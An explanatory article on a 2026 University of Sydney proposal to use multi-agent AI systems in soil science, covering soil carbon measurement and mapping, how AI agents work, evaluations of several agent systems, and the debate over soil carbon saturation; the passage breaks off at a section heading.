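# AI agents for soil science: the University of Sydney proposal of May 2026

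## The paper and the soil problem it addresses

Five soil scientists published *Enhancing soil science research with multi-agent artificial intelligence systems* in the journal Frontiers in Science on 21 May 2026. They propose that researchers use teams of AI agents to speed up soil research and to help people adapt soils to a changing climate. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools. Most agents run on a large language model, an AI model trained on very large amounts of text. In a multi-agent system, several agents take different roles and criticise each other's work. The scientists illustrate the idea with one trial, in which agents produced five hypotheses about how soil stores carbon.

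The first two authors, Budiman Minasny and Alex McBratney, are professors at the University of Sydney. Minasny works on soil-landscape modelling. McBratney is Professor of Digital Agriculture and Soil Science, and the university announced his election as a Fellow of the Royal Society within a week of the paper (*Alex McBratney elected as Fellow of the Royal Society*, 2026). The other three are José Demattê of the University of São Paulo, Mercedes Román Dobarco of NEIKER, an agricultural research institute in Spain's Basque Country, and P. Smith.

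The publisher scheduled an online seminar on the paper for 2 July 2026, with three of the authors and two outside scientists. One of the outside scientists, Rattan Lal, won the World Food Prize in 2020 and is best known for his work on soil carbon. The seminar's announcement on the Chinese science-news site 科学网, *从土壤碳到气候适应，看多智能体AI如何加速土壤科学研究？* (2026), gives no funder for the work. It lists McBratney as a Laureate Fellow of the Australian Research Council, a government agency, so public money supports at least one author.

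The article proposes what its abstract calls a "novel framework". The trial shows how the framework might run on one question. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the abstract as *Enhancing soil science research with multi-agent artificial intelligence systems*.

### Why soil matters, and why it is hard to predict

About 95% of the world's food production relies on soil, according to *Exploring the Field* (Hatton, 2026), an introduction to soil science published by MDPI. Soil also holds rain in its pores and releases it to roots over days and weeks, which helps crops survive dry spells. Much of this depends on soil organisms. Trivedi (2025), in *Soil biodiversity and function under global change*, writes that they regulate both fertility and carbon storage, and warns that environmental change threatens them.

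Plants take carbon dioxide from the air and build its carbon into roots and leaves. When these die and enter the soil, microbes feed on them and release most of the carbon back into the air as carbon dioxide. The carbon in the soil's living and dead organic matter is called soil organic carbon. As Hatton notes, soil stores more carbon than all the vegetation on Earth. A small percentage change in that store moves a lot of carbon dioxide into or out of the air, so governments and participants in carbon markets want to know how much carbon the soil holds and whether that amount is rising or falling.

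Examining soil below the surface usually means digging. Pearce (2026), in *A global food crisis is nearing*, describes a British group that, for lack of other ways to look underground, strikes a metal sheet with a hammer and records the echoes on a mobile phone. Microwave satellites have estimated the moisture of the top few centimetres of soil for more than a decade, so Pearce goes too far in writing that no satellite can measure soil moisture. However, these satellites are of little direct help below that depth.

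Soil varies so much from place to place that a few holes give a poor picture of it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, used measurements from 308 Australian paddocks. The top 10 centimetres held between 1.1 and 93.0 grams of organic carbon per kilogram of soil, with a median of 18.0. Climate presumably explains part of this range, since the median was 39.7 in cool, wet Tasmania and 11.8 in Queensland, but the lowest and highest values both came from Victoria. The surveyors generally aimed to take ten cores from a square 25 metres across, because carbon can differ noticeably between two holes a few paces apart. In most soils, carbon also decreases with depth, because litter and most roots enter near the top.

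Soil carbon also changes slowly, so a real trend can hide behind this patchiness. The Australian survey team went back in 2022–2025 to places first surveyed in 2009–2012, and Cheng and colleagues caution that variation within a field may still exceed the change that monitoring is meant to detect. Some arithmetic shows why. The carbon stock of a layer, in tonnes per hectare, is

stock = C × BD × d × (1 − CF) × 0.1

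where C is the carbon concentration in grams per kilogram, BD the soil's bulk density in grams per cubic centimetre, d the layer's thickness in centimetres, and CF the fraction of the soil's mass that is stones. A stone-free soil with the median concentration of 18 and a bulk density of 1.3 holds 23.4 tonnes per hectare in its top 10 centimetres.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that better management adds 0.3 tonnes a year and that single cores within the field vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 4 grams per kilogram. After five years the concentration has risen by about 1.2 grams per kilogram. The average of ten cores has a standard error of about 1.3, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.8, which is larger than the change itself. For the change to be two standard errors from zero, the team would need nearly a hundred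 cores on each visit. Somebody has to drive to the field, pull each core, and dry and grind the soil. Because sampling takes so much labour, soil scientists turned early to methods that get more information from each sample.

### Digital soil mapping

One of those methods predicts soil properties across a landscape from sampled points and from maps of things that are easier to observe. It rests on an old idea. In *Factors of Soil Formation* (1941), a book that papers on soil data such as *LUCAS-MEGA* (2026) still cite, Hans Jenny treated soil as the product of climate, organisms, relief, parent material and time. If those five factors make the soil, then someone who knows them at a given spot should be able to say something about the soil there. McBratney, Minasny and Maria de Lourdes Mendonça Santos turned this into a recipe for prediction in 2003:

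S = f(s, c, o, r, p, a, n) + e

Here S is the soil property to be predicted at a point, f is a function that a model learns from data, and e is the remaining error. Soil scientists call the formula "scorpan", after the letters in the brackets.

| Letter | Factor | What might stand for it in a map of soil carbon |
|---|---|---|
| s | Soil: other properties already known at the point | Clay content or acidity from an older survey |
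| c | Climate | Average rainfall and temperature |
| o | Organisms, including people | Vegetation seen by satellite, land use |
| r | Relief | Height, slope and wetness from a terrain model |
| p | Parent material | The rock type on a geological map |
| a | Age | How long the land surface has been exposed |
| n | Position in space | Coordinates, or distance to the coast |

Jenny's list did not include s or n. The formula includes them because its only purpose is to predict a soil, and they help with that even though they don't explain how the soil formed.

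To map carbon, a soil scientist starts with the points where a laboratory has measured it and looks up whichever of the seven factors have been mapped at each one. The scientist then uses machine learning, which fits a model to data to predict something not yet measured. A common choice for f is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts the points using a series of yes-or-no questions (is annual rainfall above 700 millimetres? is the land under pasture?) and predicts the average carbon of the points that end up in the same group. The trees differ because each one is fitted to a different random draw of the points, and the forest's prediction is the average of theirs.

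Suppose nobody has sampled a particular hillside pasture. Existing maps show its rainfall, slope, rock and vegetation, so the scientist can feed these to the forest, which might predict 30 grams per kilogram. The scientist must then estimate e, the forest's error at the pasture. If the forest's predictions were too low by 2, 3 and 4 grams at the three nearest sampled points, its prediction for the pasture is probably too low as well, because neighbouring soils tend to share characteristics that the maps don't show. The scientist therefore estimates the pasture's error from those three errors, giving closer points more weight, and adds it to the prediction. The final figure might be 32 or 33 grams per kilogram.

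How far to trust that figure depends partly on the test used. Cheng and colleagues fitted random forests to their 308 paddocks as a baseline. To test them, they held out whole geographical clusters of paddocks, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the held-out clusters. Holding out random paddocks would have been an easier test, because most of them would have had a close neighbour in the training data. Not all soil mappers accept the harder test. Alexandre Wadoux and three colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that it is the wrong way to evaluate a map's accuracy.

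Maps of this kind now cover the whole world. Demattê, Poppiel and colleagues (2025), including Minasny, combined satellite data with machine learning to map the topsoil in *Frontiers in earth observation for global soil properties assessment*. The University of Florida also took part, and UF Innovate's *Researchers Create First High-Resolution Map of Soil Properties Across the Globe* reports that the work used more than 150,000 soil observations, some from private research data, and mapped soil at a resolution of 90 metres. The mapped properties include organic carbon stock, clay content, acidity and bulk density.

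Demattê and colleagues conclude from the maps that most farmed areas are losing carbon even as farmers fertilise them, and that organic matter is degrading rapidly in the poorest countries.

Spread evenly over the roughly 130 million square kilometres of land without permanent ice, 150,000 observations would provide one for every 870 square kilometres, or one for every 100,000 or so cells of the map. Nearly every value on such a map is therefore a prediction. Real observations also cluster, and *What can artificial intelligence do for soil health in agriculture* lists tropical and arid climates among those under-represented in soil datasets.

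### Soil spectroscopy

The other method, spectroscopy, makes each sample cheaper to analyse. To measure organic carbon directly, a laboratory sieves the soil, grinds the part finer than 2 millimetres, removes any carbon in carbonate minerals and burns the rest at high temperature. It then calculates the carbon content from the carbon dioxide released. With spectroscopy, the operator instead shines light on the sample and records the fraction reflected at each of many wavelengths.

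This works because chemical bonds vibrate, and each kind of bond absorbs light at its own set of frequencies. Bonds between carbon and hydrogen or carbon and oxygen, which are plentiful in organic matter, produce fairly distinct absorption bands in the mid-infrared (roughly 2.5 to 25 micrometres). In the near-infrared, the same bonds produce fainter, broader bands that overlap with those of water and clay. Organic matter also darkens soil in visible light. Analysts usually convert the reflected fraction R into an absorbance, A = log₁₀(1/R), so if the soil reflects a tenth of the light at some wavelength, its absorbance there is 1.

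No single wavelength gives the carbon content, because minerals and moisture affect the spectrum too. A model has to learn the combination. The laboratory takes some hundreds of samples, burns them and scans them as well, and fits an equation such as

C = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + … + bₖAₖ

where A₁ to Aₖ are the absorbances at the k wavelengths and the b's are weights that make the predicted carbon match the burned samples as closely as possible. Neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information, so analysts use a form of regression that first condenses the spectrum into a few underlying patterns. With the weights fixed, each further sample needs only a scan. Reflected light can stand in for laboratory analysis only where the laboratory has already analysed similar soils, and an equation fitted to sandy cropland may go badly wrong on volcanic soil or peat.

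The two methods complement each other because cheaper analysis provides more data points for mapping. Román Dobarco uses both to study what controls the storage and stability of soil carbon.

### The argument in four steps

Wadoux (2025) observes in *Artificial intelligence in soil science* that most of the AI used in the field is machine learning of this sort, although the term also covers methods such as expert systems and language processing. Minasny and McBratney start from the same observation and argue for a different kind of AI.

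1. **Present tools do isolated tasks.** The authors grant that machine learning works well for specific jobs such as mapping and spectroscopy. But in the abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation site they write that these tools often lack the "reasoning, contextual integration, and adaptability" that complex, changing soil systems demand. A carbon map gives an estimate for a hillside. It leaves open why the carbon is there, and what experiment would settle the matter. 科学网 describes the challenge as one of getting from recognising patterns to understanding mechanisms.

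2. **Teams of agents add planning and reasoning.** The authors envisage agents that generate hypotheses, design experiments and simulate how a changing climate will alter what soils can do. Other agents would combine readings from field sensors and satellites into digital soil twins, computer models of particular pieces of soil that measurements keep up to date.

3. **A trial on soil carbon shows this.** The authors gave the agents the question of soil carbon saturation, the hypothesis that a soil's minerals can hold only a limited amount of organic carbon. The agents went through the literature and proposed hypotheses, which then faced expert opinion and a simulated peer review, with AI agents as the referees.

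4. **So agents under human direction can speed up research and adaptation.** In research, the authors expect the gain to come in the early stages, before anyone goes into the field. For land managers, 科学网 mentions earlier warning of nutrient loss, water stress, compaction and erosion, and the chance to try out a change of management in a model first. International Environmental Technology's *AI in soil science could create a new role* (2026), written for people who monitor the environment for a living, picks out the prospect of software that interprets soil data as well as collecting it. The authors attach a condition to all of this: scientists must keep guiding and supervising the agents, whose output cannot replace expert judgement.

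## What a multi-agent AI system is

A large language model generates text one short unit, or token, at a time. A program splits the input into tokens, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. If a farmer asks a model why one pasture holds less carbon than its neighbour, the model can produce a sensible explanation from what it learned in training, but it has no information about either pasture beyond what the farmer typed.

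An agent puts the model inside a loop. At step t the model receives the record of the work so far, hₜ, and chooses an action aₜ, such as a literature search or a piece of code. Other software carries out the action and returns a result oₜ, and both go into the record:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches its step limit. The model receives the result of each action, so it can change what it does next. If a request to a soil database returns an error, for example, the model can send a corrected request. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, distinguishes agents from assistants on roughly this basis, describing agents as breaking a large objective into smaller ones and carrying out longer tasks with less direction.

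A multi-agent system runs several of these loops and passes messages between them. Each agent has its own opening instructions and sometimes its own tools. Often only the instructions differ, so the same model can serve as a "soil chemist" if instructed to give mineral explanations and as a "referee" if instructed to find faults.

Most AI in soil science today has no such loop. A typical set-up is a fixed data pipeline, whose steps a programmer has put in order in advance. Every week, a program downloads satellite images, removes the cloudy pixels, averages the rest over each field and feeds the averages to a random forest. If a sensor drifts, the pipeline goes on producing maps from bad readings unless somebody wrote a check for that fault. An agent might detect the odd readings and investigate them, but it might also choose the wrong next step, which a fixed pipeline cannot do.

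Soil scientists also use the term "agent-based model" for an older technique, the simulation of many individuals that follow simple rules. The individuals might be bacteria moving through soil pores, or farmers who plant cover crops once three of their neighbours have done so, and the modeller wants to see what pattern emerges. The agents in such a model represent the thing being studied, while the agents in the Sydney proposal do part of the research, which could include writing and running an agent-based model.

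### The abilities and roles the authors propose

In the abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation site, Minasny, McBratney and colleagues define their agents by three abilities: perceptual processing, planning and scientific reasoning.

Perceptual processing means turning raw input into something the agent can work with. If a moisture probe's reading drops from 25% to zero within a minute, the agent should discard it, because soil does not dry that fast and the likely cause is a cut cable. Planning means choosing steps and putting them in a workable order. Calculating a carbon stock requires the soil's bulk density, which is measured from an undisturbed core of known volume, so the plan has to include taking that core before anyone crumbles the soil for chemical analysis. Scientific reasoning means working out what competing explanations predict and which observation would tell them apart.

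The University of Sydney proposal gives agents four roles (building soil twins, generating hypotheses, designing experiments and simulating change), and mistakes are easier to catch in some than in others. A program that merges sensor readings can be tested against readings held back from it. A simulation can at least be rerun and compared with past records. A hypothesis can't be checked until somebody goes out and measures, so the quality of the agents' criticism matters most in that role. The researchers chose the same role for their trial. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *AI tools hold potential to enhance soil science for climate-resilient agriculture*, they gave the agents scientific literature to review, so "perception" in the trial meant reading papers.

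### One cycle, step by step

Systems that generate hypotheses mostly follow the same cycle. An invented soil question shows how it goes.

1. A scientist sets the question. Two neighbouring pastures have the same mapped rainfall, slope and rock, but one topsoil holds 30 grams of organic carbon per kilogram and the other 20. Why?
2. A search agent gathers papers and data. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes the usual technique, retrieval-augmented generation. A program finds passages that bear on the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training alone.
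3. Other agents propose explanations. One is that a past owner ploughed the poorer pasture for years, which sped up decay. Another is that the richer pasture has more iron and aluminium oxides, which bind organic matter.
4. A critic agent looks for faults. Here it might object that both explanations predict the same thing, a richer topsoil, so the existing data cannot choose between them.
5. The proposing agents revise. Ploughs rarely reach below 25 centimetres, so the ploughing explanation now predicts that the two soils are much alike beneath that depth. The oxide explanation predicts that the difference continues wherever the oxides do.
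6. A ranking agent compares the revised hypotheses and puts them in order.
7. The scientist decides what to do. She might ask the farmer about ploughing, dig to 50 centimetres in both pastures, or throw out the whole list because she knows that a dairy once spread manure on one of them.

Steps 3 to 6 can repeat many times before the scientist sees anything. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes them with four operations: a generator, a critic, a reviser and a selector. If the generator has produced a set of hypotheses Hₜ, one simple version of the next round is

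Hₜ₊₁ = S( Hₜ ∪ R(Hₜ, C(Hₜ)) )

where C produces criticisms, R rewrites the hypotheses in response, and S keeps the best of the old and new versions.

Much depends on S. AI co-scientist, Google's system, runs a tournament with the Elo ratings used in chess. Two hypotheses meet, and a language model judges which is better, sometimes after a simulated debate. If their ratings are r_A and r_B, the expected chance that A wins is

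P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

and afterwards A's rating changes by K(s − P), where s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. Two newcomers on 1,200 points each have an even chance, so with K = 32 the winner rises to 1,216. A hypothesis 200 points ahead should win about 76% of its matches. The rating therefore measures how often a hypothesis persuades the judging model. If that model has a weakness for elaborate explanations, elaborate explanations will rise.

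*TianJi* (2026), a system for atmospheric science, uses a debate modelled on an academic seminar instead of the tournament. Researcher agents argue under a host agent, and a chief-scientist agent chooses the final hypothesis. A separate part of the system then tests it. Soil science could copy the seminar fairly easily, but the testing would be harder to copy because many soil questions need new samples and some take years to answer.

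### Three systems and their tests

*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* quotes Google's description of AI co-scientist as "a virtual scientific collaborator" for generating hypotheses and research proposals. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google presented the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). Its supervisor agent divides the work among agents that generate, review, rank and improve hypotheses, group similar ones, and summarise recurring faults for the next round.

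The Google team had experts rate the system's output on 11 biomedical research goals. The average scores were 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Some existing drugs the system had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, also inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Experts had helped choose which suggestions to test. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, a result of this kind is evidence that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that gained support in vitro. The tests did not show whether the drugs help patients.

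Another test concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had worked out the answer but had not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that the DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses. This impressed the group, though a paper they published in 2023 had already reported that the DNA takes virus tails. The system supplied the last step of an explanation that was mostly in print. That is still useful, and soil science may have many such missing steps to find, because its literature is scattered over regional journals and many soil types.

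*AgriWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose work is closer to a farm adviser's. The system has a single agent, although people often group it with multi-agent systems. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the result or error message, and corrects the code. Its tools can look up fields, process satellite images, sample soil and terrain maps, read weather records and run crop simulations. The paper compares three ways of answering: a model on its own, code written and run in one pass, and code with the correction loop.

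| Kind of task | Model alone | Code in one pass | Code with correction loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value (accuracy) | 41.2% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Forecasting (normalised error; lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Outlining anomalies such as water-stressed areas (overlap; 1 is perfect) | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| "What if" questions, such as less irrigation (success) | 14.5% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

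The loop helped most on tasks with many steps. In forecasting, for example, the one-pass version sometimes combined monthly rainfall with daily temperature, and the loop caught the mismatch. About 35% of first attempts at code contained bugs, and the agent recovered from 92% of those.

These gains are probably too large, though. As Zhang and colleagues describe the loop, the program that marks the answers also runs inside it, and for numerical questions it checks whether the answer is close enough to a reference value. The agent could therefore try again up to 20 times using the program's feedback, which a farmer would not have. The overall accuracy is also given as 57.6% in one part of the paper and 73.8% in another, without an explanation. And an answer to a "what if" question counts as correct if it agrees with a crop simulator, which may itself be wrong about the field.

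Removing the correction loop lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 50.6%, but removing the satellite data lowered it to 41.5%, so access to data mattered more than second attempts. The loop also seems to help only when the model is capable enough. On multiple-choice questions, it raised a larger model's score from 67% to 74% but lowered a smaller model's from 58% to 41%.

EarthLink is similar to AgriWorld, but it is for climate research rather than farms and covers more of the research process. According to *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, a scientist asks a question in ordinary language, and the system plans an analysis, writes the code and produces a report with results the scientist can trace back. Unlike conventional software that calls tools in a set routine, EarthLink stores experience from earlier runs and uses it to improve later ones, according to *Earth Science Foundation Models* (2026).

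Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EarthLink*, tested a multi-agent system on tasks that ranged from comparing climate models with observations to diagnosing complex climate phenomena. Several experts who reviewed the output rated the system as comparable to a junior researcher in some aspects of the work. This is encouraging for the Sydney proposal, since much of soil science also consists of fetching, cleaning and comparing data. But climate scientists have decades of standardised model output, all of it online, while soil data are patchier and are often stored in formats that nobody has reconciled.

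### Whether several agents do better than one

None of these results shows that a team beats a single agent. AI co-scientist's performance might come from the amount of computing it uses, and AgriWorld did well with one agent. A fair comparison has to give a single agent and a team the same tools and budget.

Yubin Kim and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, using models from three companies, for 180 combinations in all. The results depended heavily on the task:

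- On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. Different agents could study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time.
- On searching the web for hard-to-find facts, a coordinated team gained almost nothing (0.2%), and a team whose members talked directly to each other gained about 9%.
- On planning tasks in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

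The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where a player must craft items in the right order from a limited stock. When agents divide such a task, each has only part of the information, and the messages between them use up budget that a single agent would use for thinking. Kim and colleagues also found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so if that threshold holds, a single agent will now be enough for more kinds of work.

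Anthropic reported a larger gain for teams in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). On the company's internal test of research questions, a lead agent with several helpers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. The helpers could search in parallel, each filling its own record. But Anthropic also reported that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. On a related public test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the advantage may come from using more tokens.

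Debate between agents has done less well than parallel searching. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. The methods often failed to beat a much simpler one, which asks a single model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Choi, Zhu and Li reached a similar conclusion in *Debate or Vote* (2025), where voting accounted for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. They also offered a mathematical reason. Let pₜ be an agent's belief in the correct answer after t rounds. In their model of debate,

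E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ

so another round changes individual beliefs but, on average, moves them no closer to the truth. The model assumes that agents only exchange opinions. It does not cover a critic that runs a calculation or finds a contradicting paper, because then new information enters the discussion.

Voting helps only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. Suppose each of five referee agents wrongly approves a bad hypothesis 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority approves it about 6% of the time. If all five run on the same model and make exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 20%, and the scientist sees unanimous approval. Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as an unsolved problem that agents built on the same model and given the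 same sources tend to share biases and can reach a false consensus. The obvious remedy is to use different models, which Hangfan Zhang and colleagues found did improve debate.

Most of these benchmarks use questions with known answers, unlike the problem of judging a new soil hypothesis. There is less evidence on open-ended ideas. *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (2025), a survey, reports that a team of virtual scientists with different backgrounds produced significantly more original research ideas than a single agent did. But it is easier to produce an original idea than a sound one, and an idea may be original because experts have good reason to avoid it.

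*Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* compared nine ways of controlling agents on a working soybean research farm, in jobs ranging from single tasks to a whole season. The context that human experts had supplied was the dominant factor over long stretches of work. Having an agronomist write down how the farm runs may therefore help more than adding agents.

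All this suggests using teams of agents for only some of the tasks in the Sydney proposal. Searching the literature divides well, since one agent can read about minerals while another reads about microbes. Generating hypotheses probably does too, provided that the agents differ in more than their instructions. Designing an experiment looks more like the planning tasks, because sampling depth affects the number of cores, which changes the cost and therefore how many sites researchers can visit. One agent should probably handle the whole design, with a critic to check it at the end. Simulating change also runs in sequence, though separate agents could run separate climate scenarios. Nobody has yet tested this on soil tasks, so these suggestions are guesses based on other fields.

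### The objection that soil science needs theory first

Some soil scientists doubt that AI can supply what the field most lacks. Philippe Baveye of the Saint Loup Research Institute in France argues that soil scientists should stop amassing data without a theory to identify which data matter. He makes this case in *Why a mechanistic theory of soils is crucially important*, a forum article published in final form in the journal SOIL on 22 December 2025. A mechanistic theory describes how a process works, usually in equations, and so shows which quantities drive it. Baveye cites earlier work by Minasny and McBratney among the calls for data-driven soil research.

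His best example is Edgar Buckingham's 1907 theory, worked out from physics, of how water moves through soil that is only partly wet. The theory depended on how tightly the soil holds its water, a quantity called matric potential, and on how easily water flows at each level of wetness. It left out soil texture, which surveyors had long recorded because it was easy to measure. No field instrument for matric potential existed yet, so people learned from the theory what to build. The first instrument appeared a year later, and many others followed over the next half century.

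Without a theory, according to Baveye, statistical methods cannot tell relevant information from irrelevant. He points to studies in which researchers deliberately added a painting or a photograph of a colleague to the data behind a model, and got statistically stronger patterns. He also describes global maps of soil temperature, made with machine learning, that showed larger swings at 5 to 15 centimetres than at 0 to 5. Physics rules this out. A temperature swing of size A₀ at the surface shrinks with depth z as

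A(z) = A₀ e^(−z/d)

where d is about 12 centimetres for the daily cycle in a typical moist soil. Between the middles of those two layers, the daily swing should fall by nearly half. Somebody could spot the error because the theory of heat flow exists. For much of soil biology, no comparable theory would expose a bad map.

Baveye was writing about machine learning, five months before the Sydney paper came out. The paper agrees with part of his criticism, that current tools are short on reasoning. The two disagree about whether AI can help with theory or only increases the demand for data.

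Baveye's objection applies to models that look for correlations in a table of measurements. The best reply, which the Sydney proposal does not include, is that a team of agents can start from a mechanism and work out what to measure, as the agents in the pasture example did when they found a reason to dig below the plough layer. This fits well with Baveye's own example of viruses that infect soil bacteria. He would rather build a model from what scientists know about viruses elsewhere, and test it on one or two pairs of virus and bacterium, than spend years counting every virus in the soil. Agents could draft such models, run them under many assumptions and identify the quantity to measure, which is the unknown that changes the outcome most.

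The agents would also have existing models to build on. *Soil carbon models, process realism, and AI* (2026) describes a new generation of process models, such as Millennial v2 and MIMICS, that represent microbes and minerals explicitly and in more measurable terms. Older models reduced much of this to a few general rates of decay. Agents could look for places where two of the newer models disagree and propose an experiment to decide between them.

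This reply answers the charge that AI works only by correlation, at least for agents that can run equations. It is a weaker answer to another of Baveye's complaints, that the soil literature is full of "myths". One example he gives is that biochar, a charcoal made for adding to soil, itself raises crop yields. He thinks that in many cases the nutrients it initially contains raise yields, and only for a short time. Minasny has some sympathy with these doubts, since he and Baveye co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the evidence for biochar's benefits limited. Agents that learn soil science from published papers will encounter the popular claim far more often than the correction. A critic agent that has read the same papers may well miss the error, and a scientist will need to know already where the literature is weak to catch it.

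## Soil carbon saturation, the question given to the agents

Minasny, McBratney and colleagues tried out their agents on a question that soil scientists have not settled. According to Landscape Contractor's *How AI tools can help secure a vital resource*, the agents had to generate ideas about how soils store carbon and what controls their storage limits. That wording implies that soils have such limits. A 2023 paper reopened the argument over whether anyone can detect a limit in farmland, and some soil scientists think the answer makes little practical difference.

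### How soil keeps carbon

Microbes release most plant carbon within a few years. Begill, Schweizer and colleagues mixed ground barley litter into 21 German farm soils, and within two years microbes had turned about four-fifths of the litter's carbon into carbon dioxide (*Increased Retention of Litter‐Derived Organic Carbon With Increasing Initial Carbon Content*, 2025).

The carbon that stays takes two main forms. Particulate organic carbon is in loose fragments of leaf, stem and root that microbes have not finished digesting, and it typically lasts for years to decades. Mineral-associated organic carbon is attached to fine mineral particles and typically lasts for decades to centuries. Dissolved compounds from roots and litter can stick directly to a mineral surface, or microbes can eat them first and leave their own remains there when they die. Microbes have more trouble reaching carbon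 once it is attached. Clay and silt hold most of the mineral-associated carbon because a gram of clay has far more surface than a gram of sand.

Laboratories usually separate the two forms by size. A technician breaks up the soil's crumbs in water, by shaking or with ultrasound, and washes the mixture through a sieve with holes of about 50 micrometres. Whatever passes through counts as mineral-associated. Treatment that is too gentle leaves clay trapped in crumbs on the sieve, while treatment that is too harsh breaks plant fragments into pieces small enough to pass through and be counted as mineral-associated carbon.

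### Hassink's estimate of the limit

A soil has only so much mineral surface, so it seems to follow that its minerals can hold only so much carbon. This is the saturation hypothesis. In 1997 the Dutch soil scientist Jan Hassink compared soils under grass or natural vegetation and found that those with more fine particles held more carbon on them. He used the trend to estimate a soil's capacity:

capacity (g C per kg soil) = 4.09 + 0.37 × (percentage of particles under 20 micrometres)

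If 40% of a soil consists of such particles, its capacity is 4.09 + 14.8, or 18.9 grams of carbon per kilogram. If the particles now hold 12 grams, there is room for another 6.9. In the top 30 centimetres of a stone-free soil with a density of 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre, that is 6.9 × 1.3 × 30 × 0.1, or about 27 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Soil scientists call this unused capacity the saturation deficit. *The missing number* (2026), a post from Raphael Viscarra Rossel's research group in Australia, describes it as the remaining room for more stable carbon.

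Hassink's line ran through the middle of his data, so it described a typical well-vegetated soil, and some soils held more than their supposed capacity. Later researchers have mostly drawn a line along the top of the data instead. Georgiou and colleagues did this in *Global stocks and capacity of mineral-associated soil organic carbon* (2022), using 1,144 soil profiles from around the world. They estimated that soil minerals hold 42% of the carbon they could near the surface and 21% in deeper layers.

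### Why a soil can stop gaining carbon before it is full

Suppose that F tonnes of new mineral-associated carbon form on a hectare each year, and that a fraction k of the existing stock C decays each year. Then

dC/dt = F − kC

and the stock levels off at C = F/k, where gains equal losses. With F = 0.5 and k = 0.01, that is 50 tonnes. If the farmer doubles the inputs, the stock eventually doubles to 100, and in this model it can go on rising for as long as she can find more plant material.

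A mineral limit M slows the gains as the surfaces fill up:

dC/dt = F(1 − C/M) − kC

The stock now levels off at F/(k + F/M). If M is 100 tonnes, it levels off at 33 tonnes with the original inputs, 50 with twice those inputs, and 67 with four times. The stock can't exceed 100 tonnes, however much plant material is added.

In both models the carbon stock levels off over time, so a field trial in which carbon rises for thirty years and then stops doesn't show that the minerals are full. The models differ in how the stock responds when inputs increase. *The six rights of how and when to test for soil C saturation* (Six, Doetterl and colleagues, 2024) defines saturation as a lack of response to additional carbon.

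Even if soil carbon responded only weakly to more inputs, that would not prove that minerals are the cause. Craig, Mayes and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation in *Biological mechanisms may contribute to soil carbon saturation patterns*. Microbes produce much of the carbon that ends up on minerals. If competition or predators hold down the number of microbes, each extra tonne of plant material will add less mineral-associated carbon, even if the minerals have plenty of free surface.

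### The German survey that found no ceiling

Begill, Don and Poeplau (2023), in *No detectable upper limit of mineral-associated organic carbon in temperate agricultural soils*, looked for an upper limit in samples from Germany's national survey of farm soils. A random selection would have included few carbon-rich soils, which are the most likely to be saturated. The team therefore chose 20 of the 3,104 topsoils from each 10-gram interval of carbon per kilogram, up to 80 grams, and added all 29 suitable soils above that. The 189 soils held between 5 and 118 grams of carbon per kilogram and were 3% to 77% clay.

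If soil minerals can hold only so much carbon, mineral-associated carbon should level off as total carbon rises, with the excess staying in loose fragments of organic matter. Begill and colleagues instead found that it rose in proportion to total carbon, making up about 86% of the total in cropland and 72% in grassland, from the soils poorest in carbon to the richest. They also found no levelling off when they sorted the soils by texture.

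Begill and colleagues also calculated the loading, the amount of carbon per kilogram of fine particles. It ranged from 9 to 260 grams and was often higher in sandier soils. Among soils with few fine particles, the three richest averaged 172 grams, compared with 89 for the three richest among soils with the most fine particles. If fine particles can hold that much carbon where they are sparse, they are probably not full at about half that amount where they are plentiful. The researchers compare the carbon to a city that builds skyscrapers on a small island but spreads out where it has land. Microscope studies by other groups support this explanation. They found carbon piled up in patches, with new carbon settling mainly on the old.

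The straight line for cropland is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it looks. Mineral-associated carbon is most of total carbon, so a graph of one against the other will be nearly straight unless many of the soils have reached a ceiling. The sample also included no cropland soil with more than 79 grams of carbon per kilogram.

### The replies, and the argument over method

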